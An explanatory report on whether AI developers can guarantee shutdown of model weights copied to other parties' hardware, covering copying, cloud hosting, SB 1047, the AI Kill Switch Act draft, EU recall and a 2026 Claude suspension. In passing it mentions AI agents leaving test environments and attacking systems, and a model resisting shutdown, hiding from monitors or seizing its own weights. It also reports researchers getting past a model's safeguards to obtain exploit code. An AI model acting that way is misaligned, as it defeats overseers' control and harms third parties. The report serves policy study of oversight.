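# Can a developer guarantee shutdown of AI model weights copied to hardware it does not operate?

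## What does it mean to shut down a copied model?

Shutting down an AI model means stopping it from running and keeping it stopped. A developer, the organisation that trained the model, may want this because the model has proved dangerous, criminals have found a use for it, or a regulator demands it. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can end the programs that run it. But many models also run elsewhere. Cloud companies host them for a fee, some customers install them on their own premises, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Whether a developer can still guarantee a shutdown then depends on what counts as a shutdown and who controls each machine.

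### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first few for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta: 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The numbers do nothing by themselves. A program multiplies them with numbers that represent the user's text, adds up the products, and repeats this many times to produce the next piece of text. For Llama 3, this program is fewer than 300 lines long. Nearly all the expense is in producing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the software that runs one is often free.

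Running a model therefore takes weights, software, suitable chips and electricity. Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, illustrates the upper end of these requirements. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, gives a single command that starts it on eight NVIDIA B300 processors. One server holds all eight, and vLLM reports that the model barely fits. NVIDIA rates that server at 14.5 kilowatts, roughly what seven electric kettles draw. The server is expensive, but an organisation that has one and has downloaded the weights can start the model without anything further from Moonshot AI.

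### Copying the file

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10 gigabit-per-second link can transfer that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured an earlier Moonshot AI model with a trillion weights at 958.52 gigabytes, which would take just under 13 minutes. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as only 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes on the same link. The file is this small because the developer stores the weights in a four-bit format, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. A busy network would take longer, though hardly long enough to matter. Storage is not an obstacle either, since the B300 server has eight internal drives of 3.84 terabytes each, according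 to NVIDIA, which is enough for 19 copies of Kimi K3.

Copying a file only requires reading it, which leaves the original unchanged, so a developer that inspects its weights after a theft will find them intact. Evidence of the copying exists only if some system recorded it, such as a log of who opened the file or a monitor that detected a terabyte leaving the network. The developer can set up such records on its own machines, but on anyone else's, the operator (whoever controls the machine on which a copy is stored or runs) decides whether to keep logs and can alter them afterwards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that someone with a downloaded copy can modify it, compress it and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Even a developer that has counted every copy it handed out therefore cannot count the copies others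 have made from them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical, traceable objects, but that model weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges.

### Releasing weights and offering a service

Howard distinguishes between releasing a model and deploying it. To *release* a model is to hand its weights and code to someone else, free or for money. To *deploy* it is to build and run a system that uses them, such as a chatbot or an interface to which other companies' programs send requests. Users of a deployed service exchange text with the model, but the weights stay with the host. The host can therefore monitor use, cut off accounts, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Toh and Jain list these powers and observe that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

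An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a fuller definition, in which the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which converts text into the units that the model processes), a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who receives all of these can offer their own service. On the day Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, Willison noted that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers. NVIDIA (2026) also runs a trial service for Kimi K3, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. If Moonshot AI closed its own service, these other companies would still have everything they need to run the model.

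### Five acts that go by the name of shutdown

In the mildest form of shutdown, the developer blocks users by canceling their accounts or closing the public interface. The model may still be loaded in the chips' memory, answering the developer's own staff or continuing jobs it started earlier.

Stopping the model's running instances (the copies loaded in memory and working) goes further. This ends the programs and clears the memory, but the weights file remains on disk. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* guide has the operator download the weights to persistent storage before starting the programs that load them. The first load can take tens of minutes, so an operator who only ends those programs can have the model running again in about that time.

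Preventing a restart requires removing the ability to load the file again, for example by locking the accounts allowed to start programs or withholding the key to an encrypted file. Locking an account protects only the system it belongs to. If the file is readable, someone can copy it to another server and run it there. Deleting the file prevents this but leaves backups and other duplicates, such as one an engineer put on a test machine. Deleting every copy requires a complete list of them, which a developer cannot compile once a readable copy has left its control.

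The more drastic of these acts do not always accomplish the milder ones. For example, after the file is deleted from a disk, an instance that has already loaded it can keep running until someone ends it. This report is about *full shutdown*, which means that every copy within the promised scope stops running and cannot restart without permission. Statutes and bills define that scope in different ways. Full shutdown does not require deletion, because an encrypted file can stay on a customer's disk and do no harm as long as nobody can obtain the key and no readable duplicate exists.

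### Six places where a copy may be

How much of this a developer can do itself depends on where the copy is. The table lists locations from the most developer control over the machine to the least.

| Where the copy is | Who controls the machine | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own machines | The developer | Access, software, chips and power |
| Rented cloud machines | The cloud company owns the hardware; the developer directs the software | Its account, its programs and its stored file |
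| A partner's hosted service | The partner | Updates, and whatever the contract reserves to the developer |
| Encrypted weights at a customer's site | The customer | The decryption key |
| Readable weights at a customer's site | The customer | Support, updates and future business |
| Published or stolen weights | Anyone, often someone unknown | Nothing that the copy needs |

A developer that rents hardware already depends on another company to shut a model down. In the procedure that CoreWeave, a cloud company, describes for Kimi K3, the customer uploads the weights to CoreWeave's storage and creates a deployment that points to them, and CoreWeave schedules the work on its own chips. A developer that rents this way can order the deployment ended and the stored file deleted, but the cloud company's systems carry out both orders. This arrangement is common for models in use. *CloakLM* (2026),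 a paper on protecting weights from theft, notes that training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while finished models are served from rented chips and shared data centres across many regions. Developers therefore often have less control over the copies they would need to stop.

When a partner hosts the model, the developer may have no account on the machines and have to ask the partner's staff to shut the model down. A partner with a contract and a reputation to protect will usually comply, which is why the table places this case above a customer's own premises. Yet the developer can have more technical control over encrypted weights at a customer's site than over readable weights at a friendly partner. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes encrypted weights that anyone may copy but only authorised hardware can use. Howard wrote in 2024 that no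 technical means exists to confine a release to a particular group. That is true of readable weights, but for encrypted weights it depends on whether the hardware keeps the key and the decrypted weights away from the customer.

If the customer's copy is readable, the developer at least knows whom to contact or sue. For example, the Kimi K3 licence requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially. A company that ignored this clause would risk a lawsuit, but its copy of the model would still run.

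Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has a list of who holds copies. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in its 2024 report on open weights that developers cannot rescind access after publication. Websites can take a model down, but people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party controls distribution. Theft leaves the developer in a similar position, and the thief never accepted a licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although an undetected theft would not be counted.

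### Why one readable copy is enough

The case against a guarantee is short:

1. A guarantee of full shutdown covers every copy within its scope, so a single copy that goes on running breaks it.
2. A developer can stop a copy on a distant machine only if running that copy depends on something that the developer can withhold, such as a key, an account or a permission that expires.
3. A readable copy on another party's machine, with that party's own software, chips and power, depends on nothing of the kind.
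4. So once such a copy exists within the scope of the promise, the developer cannot guarantee full shutdown.

The second step holds even though a developer could in principle break into the machine and stop the model by force. Doing so would create legal trouble, and it works only if the machine has a weakness the developer can find and is connected to a network, which the operator can prevent by unplugging the cable.

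Operators of copied models can be persuaded or compelled to shut them down. Courts can issue orders, and large models need equipment that is hard to hide. NTIA says legal measures such as takedown requests are more likely to work on large, heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The data-centre company can then withhold chips and power even though the developer cannot. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise proposes shifting governance to the hardware, which can be physically inspected. These measures make a shutdown more likely, but a developer who promises one is still predicting what other people will do. Large models also don't always need a data centre. Willison relays a report that a compressed version of the trillion-weight Kimi K2 ran at a usable speed on two computers, each with Apple's M3 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes of memory.

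The developer can also narrow the guarantee to "every copy on machines that we operate." It may well be able to keep that promise, but the promise leaves out the copies that would matter most after a leak. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, criticized the broader promise when early drafts of California's SB 1047 called for a "full shutdown" capability. He wrote that users had downloaded Llama 3 more than eight million times in the preceding month, and that no developer could shut down or rescind files that millions of people held. Brooks worked for Stability AI, a company known for an open model, and had an interest in the outcome, but NTIA and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* support his technical point.

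### Guarantee, high probability, best efforts

In the strict sense, a *guarantee* of shutdown holds in every case that its stated assumptions allow. Even a guarantee for a model run only on the developer's own machines must assume that no copy has ever left them. A weaker promise can still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee.

If a developer can stop each copy only with *high probability*, the chance of stopping all of them can fall quickly as the number of copies grows. If 100 copies each have a 99% chance of stopping on command, and failures are independent, the chance that all 100 stop is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of stopping them all, the developer would need about a 99.99% chance for each. If failures had a common cause, the chance that all the copies stop would be higher, but a single fault could also leave many of them running. These calculations cover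 only copies that the developer knows about.

A promise of *best efforts* covers only the developer's conduct. A developer that withdraws its keys, writes to every customer and asks every website to take the file down has kept that promise even if a thousand copies still run. Those steps can still help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. It is hard to say how much effort is enough to keep such a promise. Brooks also raised this complaint about SB 1047. Where the bill fell back on words like "reasonable", he expected developers to learn what those words required only from a jury at trial.

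## What shutdown capability do laws and bills require?

California and federal lawmakers have drafted several requirements that developers of the largest AI models be able to shut those models down. Two bills set out the duty in detail: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. Phrases such as "controlled by a developer" and "hosted service" mean that neither bill clearly obliges a developer to stop a copy on a customer's server or one that a stranger has downloaded.

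### How SB 1047 came to leave out other people's copies

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

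The drafters changed the meaning of "full shutdown" several times. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined it as ending the operation of a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person". "Person" meant any individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation. Read literally, the bill required the developer to be able to stop copies held by any such person. The bill defined "developer" separately and the drafters did not use that word here, which counts against reading "a person" as only the developer. The clause also covered any computer "remotely provided by agreement", which would include rented cloud machines.

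By early June the drafters had replaced "a person" with the developer and anyone operating a large computing cluster. They also made an exception for models received under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. The licence attached to a public download seems to qualify, since anyone may accept it without negotiation. A business customer with a negotiated licence fell outside the exception, but the definition still did not cover its own server unless the developer or a cluster operator had custody, control or possession of it.

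The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then proposed a simpler definition. A full shutdown would stop the training of a model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The final bill also limited the model itself to "a covered model controlled by a developer", so the definition no longer included any copy under someone else's control.

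The committee's second reason for rewriting the rules on copies was to close a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements, so a developer could have trained a model, copied the file to other hardware and claimed an exemption for the copy. The committee made developers responsible for derivatives as well as models, so under the final bill a developer could not avoid the shutdown duty by moving its own copy to another machine.

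The bill never defined "controlled". The word plainly covers a model on the developer's own servers and excludes a file on a stranger's laptop. A partner's hosted service is harder to classify, because the developer may have a contractual right to demand a shutdown but no technical means to carry it out. Encrypted weights at a customer's site raise the opposite problem, since the customer owns the machine but the developer may hold the decryption key. If the bill had become law, courts would probably have had to settle both cases.

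### The open-model objection and the committee's answer

Open-model developers saw the shutdown clause as a threat to publishing weights at all. Brooks, as the previous section described, complained that nobody can recall files that millions of people hold. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, in a letter the Assembly committee quoted, that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they had no control over. It thought responsibility should rest with the user who intended the harm, and it called the June exception for standard licences difficult to interpret and insufficient.

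The committee replied that the bill covered only models that developers controlled. It said its amendments allowed developers to put the shutdown capability into the hardware used to train or run a model instead of into the model. It added that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide sympathetic to the final bill, likewise says that once a model's weights are released, the developer does not control other people's copies and the shutdown requirement does not apply to them.

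I take this to be a good answer to the charge that the bill demanded the impossible.

It also concedes that there would be no shutdown for a published model. A developer could have carried out a "full shutdown", as the bill defined it, while every downloaded copy of a dangerous model kept running on machines around the world.

The final bill instead addressed the risks of publishing weights before a developer released them. A developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and its tests had to account for later modifications by others. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. The new definition of shutdown therefore did not resolve the Chamber's concern about responsibility for other people's uses, because those uses still affected whether the developer could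 publish.

### The duty on cloud companies

SB 1047 also placed a duty on companies that rent out computing power, which could have applied to copies the developer did not control. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis (2024) described this duty as having the ability to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency. The June text covered only resources that a customer was using to train a covered model, but the final bill extended this to resources "being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". The cloud company would therefore have needed the ability to shut down a model that a customer had downloaded and was running on a large rented cluster.

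The size limits excluded many copies. A cluster counted only if its theoretical capacity was at least 10^20 operations per second, and the duty applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. At its theoretical peak, the smallest such cluster would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The single eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3 is far smaller than that cluster. The penalties were modest for a large cloud company, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a $10 million cap for related violations.

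The bill would have required each developer to describe, in its own safety protocol, the conditions under which it would shut a model down. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but the bill gave no state official the power to order a shutdown directly.

### "Reasonable assurance" and certainty

The April text exempted a developer from the shutdown duty if it made a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The California Legislature later replaced these words with a requirement to "provide reasonable assurance". The text before the Assembly committee in June specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

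The committee removed the exemption, partly because it required developers to judge a model before it existed. The committee kept "reasonable assurance" as the standard for a developer's safety protocol, but the final bill replaced it with "reasonable care". The sympathetic guide defines this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, so a developer could meet the standard and still be wrong.

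All of these phrases concern how confident a developer must be that its model will not cause serious harm. The clause on full shutdown required the developer to have that capability, without any such qualification. The final bill therefore came close to requiring a guarantee for copies under the developer's control, but it did not require the developer to shut down any other copies.

### Four capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act

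Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress on July 23, 2026. The bill binds nobody unless Congress enacts it. Lieu argues that the government lacks a proper procedure for AI emergencies, and he cites the export directive that led to the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 as an improvised substitute.

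The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* dated July 13, 2026, which Lieu's office posted, would not impose the capability directly. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to issue rules. Those rules would require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from processing inputs and producing outputs.
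2. Terminate user access.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

Terminating or suspending access only blocks users, while stopping inference stops the model itself from running. The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what else the company must be able to do. The most useful addition would be a requirement to prevent a restart, but the text does not mention restarts.

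The Secretary would also have to consider graduated measures. A company might first slow the model, limit users' access or reduce its computing power. It might disable one capability, or move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to weigh the risk of any of these steps disrupting critical infrastructure. These measures make sense for a service, where the host can adjust a running system, but not for a readable copy on a customer's machine.

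Whether the four capabilities must extend to the copy on the customer's server depends on the phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity". If a model remains the company's technology wherever it runs, the company must be able to stop that copy. If the phrase means only what the company operates, the duty does not apply to the copy. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the draft, which defines covered companies by what they operate and host. The broader reading would require a company with readable copies elsewhere to maintain a capability it cannot have. A developer that had supplied only encrypted weights, and could stop them by withholding a key, might comply on either reading.

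### Who would have to comply

A company is a covered entity only if it meets three tests involving an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It must operate that AI system or another system that incorporates it. It must make the AI system available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must together have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the AI system in the previous calendar year.

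A company that only publishes weights would ordinarily not meet these tests. A file offered for download is not a hosted service, and "other similar mechanism" would have to be read very broadly to include it. The company also might not operate the model for anyone. A company that also sells access to the model could be covered if its revenue were high enough. The draft would then clearly apply to the company's own service, but whether it applied to downloaded copies would be as uncertain as it is for copies at a customer's site.

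A company can meet the three tests without having trained the model. Under the draft's wording, a cloud company that hosts someone else's model can be a covered entity, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a requirement for developers. This makes the bill more useful for copies at a partner's site, because the duty can fall on the company that runs the machines. The revenue test limits the benefit. A host that earned $400 million a year from Kimi K3 would be exempt, as would any number of smaller hosts serving the same weights.

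The draft would not cover a customer that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff, because that customer is not making the model available to a third party. It also exempts entities that operate a model, or offer it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. No one would have a clear duty to be able to stop these copies, though they could matter a great deal in an emergency.

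These boundaries could change, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. One factor the Secretary would have to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The Secretary could use this factor to include companies that publish weights, because their models are hardest to stop, or to exclude them, because they cannot comply for copies they do not control. When Lieu argued in August that the bill was urgent, he pointed instead to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights to themselves (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

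### What happens after a federal order

Under the draft, the Secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model hiding its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", such as a model obtaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The list does not include theft of the weights by a person, though a stolen copy might later meet the definition if the model caused enough unintended damage.

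Once it received an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records its systems collect about the model's operation. Investigators may need both to find out what went wrong. Because a shutdown under the Act doesn't delete the weights, the company would still have the means to restart the model. The duty to preserve falls on the company that receives the order, so a customer with its own copy could delete it, alter it or keep using it.

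The company would also have to notify each operator and user of the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". This clause is the most likely to reach someone with a copy on their own server, but in practice the notice would go mainly to business customers, because the developer has no list of the people who hold a published file. The draft would not require a customer that receives the notice to stop its copy, though a separate contract might.

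Finally, the company must confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. For a hosted service, inspectors can examine the company's own systems. If the order covered copies elsewhere, they would also need access to customers' machines, but the draft does not specify whose premises they may inspect. The draft does let the Secretary issue subpoenas and investigate within the United States and, where other law permits, abroad, which could help to find a copy at a known customer.

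The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days of its issue.

A company that violated the Act could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the provisions on emergency orders. At the higher rate, penalties would total $500 million after 25 days, which equals the yearly revenue that brings a company under the Act. These penalties give a large company a strong reason to build a working shutdown for its own service, but they have no such effect on a downloader who is not a covered entity.

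The draft also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This applies to emergency orders as well. A company whose shutdown failed because of a software fault might therefore escape a penalty even though the model ran for several more weeks.

The table sets the two bills side by side, assuming that the model is large enough for each.

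| Where the copy runs | SB 1047 as passed | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | The developer must be able to stop it | The developer must be able to stop it, if it meets the revenue test |
| A partner's hosted service | Depends on whether the developer "controls" the copy; a large cluster's operator may have a duty | The partner has the duty if it meets the tests; the developer's duty is unclear |
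| A customer's own server | No duty on the developer unless it "controls" the copy | No duty on a customer that uses the model internally; the developer's duty is unclear |
| A stranger's machine, from a company that only publishes weights | No shutdown duty on the developer | The company is ordinarily not covered |

### California's order and report of 2026

California returned to the subject after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the order did not itself require companies to install a kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts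 to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and described an emergency shutoff as a proposal under consideration.

California already had a law on the largest models, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls it a compromise after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and manage safety incidents, and to report critical incidents to the state. CalMatters says the law requires transparency rather than imposing regulatory control.

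The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that large developers demonstrate their ability to shut models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This goes further than SB 1047's duty to implement a shutdown capability, because a developer would have to show that the capability works. Random Length News, a California newspaper, describes the same proposal as a requirement for verified containment protocols.

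State officials would also be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, officials could act on evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

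The California proposal would let officials act earlier than the federal draft, which requires that an incident has already occurred. An earlier order could matter because the developer may still be able to stop a model before anyone has copied it to another machine. Once a readable copy is on hardware the developer does not operate, an order to the developer would not reach it under either proposal. The state would need authority over the copy's operator or the company supplying its computing power.

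These recommendations are not law. UA.News notes that they need legislative approval and that California does not currently have the proposed power. CalMatters reports that legislators could introduce new bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7, 2026.

### Recall in Europe and revoked licences

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, uses product-safety terms. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

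The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built around models. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. For published weights, this could require the provider to take down its download page, but it would not affect existing copies. Recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, or to take it out of service or disable its use by deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A recall could therefore be meant to cover a business with a downloaded copy, but not a hobbyist.

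The definition of a recall depends on what a measure aims to achieve, so a provider could carry one out without disabling every copy. It could withdraw keys, stop providing updates and ask customers to delete their files. For weights that anyone may download, a duty to recall is therefore closer to a duty of best efforts than to a guarantee of shutdown.

A contract can also place a duty on the customer. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), as enacted in 2024, took this approach to hidden labels that identify images, video and audio as AI-generated. A large provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling function. If the provider knew that a licensee had disabled the function, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The Attorney General could seek a court order against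 a licensee that continued.

This law was about labels, but the same method could apply to an emergency shutdown. It would put a legal duty on the person who can stop the copy, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do for a customer using a model internally. The method works only if the provider knows who the licensee is and finds out about the breach.

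## What can a developer switch off when a cloud partner runs the model?

When a cloud partner runs the model on its own machines, the developer usually has to ask the partner to switch it off. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models from all customers, including those who used them through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's own interface stopped responding in under five hours. Anthropic and the cloud companies announced only that access had ended.

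### Who operates Claude on a partner's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude in two ways, and it offered both when it launched the model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in and pay through an AWS account either way, but a different company controls the machines in each case.

On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models on infrastructure that it manages, and AWS supplies the sign-in, access control and billing. For workspaces that customers created before September 18, 2026, Anthropic may run the models outside AWS. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the models itself. Anthropic's document *Claude Platform on AWS* lists AWS as the company that sets usage limits and processes customers' data on Bedrock.

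A developer that offers a model on Bedrock has to deliver it to AWS. AWS's *Data protection* says that AWS keeps a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area). After the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training it into these accounts. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and developers have no access to them. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* presents this rule as a protection for customers' data, but it also prevents a developer from ending a program or deleting a file in the accounts.

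AWS's machines need the weights in usable form to run the model. Unless special hardware hides the weights, the people who administer those machines may be able to read them too. AWS's internal permissions determine whether a particular engineer could open the file, and the rule against access by developers does not set those permissions.

The division of work is less clear on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. According to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), Microsoft describes its Claude service as running in Azure, while Anthropic processes the data and is responsible for the promised level of service. Those roles allocate legal responsibility but do not establish which company's staff can stop a program on an Azure machine.

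### From blocked accounts to deleted backups

The mildest step is to revoke credentials, the secret keys or sign-ins that identify whoever sends a request. On Bedrock, AWS checks credentials, so AWS has to revoke them. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS also handles the sign-in, but Anthropic runs the model and can refuse a request that AWS has let through. Revocation is suited to cutting off a single abusive customer. To withdraw a model from everyone this way, the operator would have to find every credential that allows its use, and some systems issue temporary credentials that keep working until they expire.

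It is simpler to close the interface, which means refusing every request for the model, whoever sends it. Anthropic can do this on its own platform, and AWS can do it on Bedrock. However, there may be several routes to close. Bedrock alone has two main interfaces for Claude, and other companies build products that pass their customers' requests on to a model. After the June suspension, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to look for alternative model names and automatic fallback rules that might still lead to the suspended models, and to check whether any supplier could still route requests to them.

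If jobs are still running when the interface closes, the operator can drain them, letting them finish while accepting no new ones, or kill them and lose the unfinished work. Draining takes seconds for short chat replies but could take far longer for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. AWS (2026) advertises a later model, Fable 5.1, for sessions that run for hours, and Google Cloud allows agents' operations of up to seven days (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*).

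An agent typically sends the model a new request at each step, so it gets no further answers once the interface is closed, even if its own program keeps running. A long request already in progress, or a batch of requests waiting to be processed, may still run. Stopping these requires control of the machines, which AWS has on Bedrock, although a customer can always stop its own agent.

The partner also controls its catalogue, the list from which customers choose a model. Removing a model from the list keeps new customers from finding it, but does not necessarily affect customers who already use it or have reserved capacity. When Google withdrew two older Gemini models on June 1, 2026, it specified that both the ordinary service and the reserved capacity had ended. Companies usually announce such retirements well ahead. On May 28, Google Cloud gave users of two preview models 50 days, until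 July 17, to switch. That is too slow for an emergency, so the partner needs a separate procedure for withdrawing a model at once.

Deletion is the hardest step. A partner may keep replicas, which are full copies of the weights that let it serve more users or keep running after a failure. It may also keep caches, which are temporary copies stored near the chips so that the model starts faster. Storage systems often retain earlier versions of a deleted file, and backups may last until a scheduled expiry date. On Bedrock, AWS would have to find and erase all of these in its own accounts. Anthropic could list what it had delivered, but not what AWS had copied since.

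When a customer adapts a model with its own data, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, which belongs to neither list. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that the customer can encrypt this copy with a key it manages and remove Bedrock's access to the key at any time. The customer can therefore stop Bedrock from using the copy, a control the developer lacks. If a partner withdrew only the original model, an adapted copy with most of the same abilities could stay in service.

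### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Within days, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

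The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security and told the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department issued the order, and calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

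Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. It did not collect the information needed to block only foreign nationals. A business customer may have thousands of employees who send requests through one account, and some requests come from automated programs rather than people.

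Anthropic complied with the order but thought it was mistaken. It argued that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

### How quickly access ended

Two independent records help date the cut-off. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's interface. Pingoru, a website that tracks outages at technology companies, preserved the notice AWS posted (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026) and a later one from the web-hosting company Netlify (*Netlify incident*, 2026). The table converts all times to US Eastern time.

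| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in two of Anthropic's products |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
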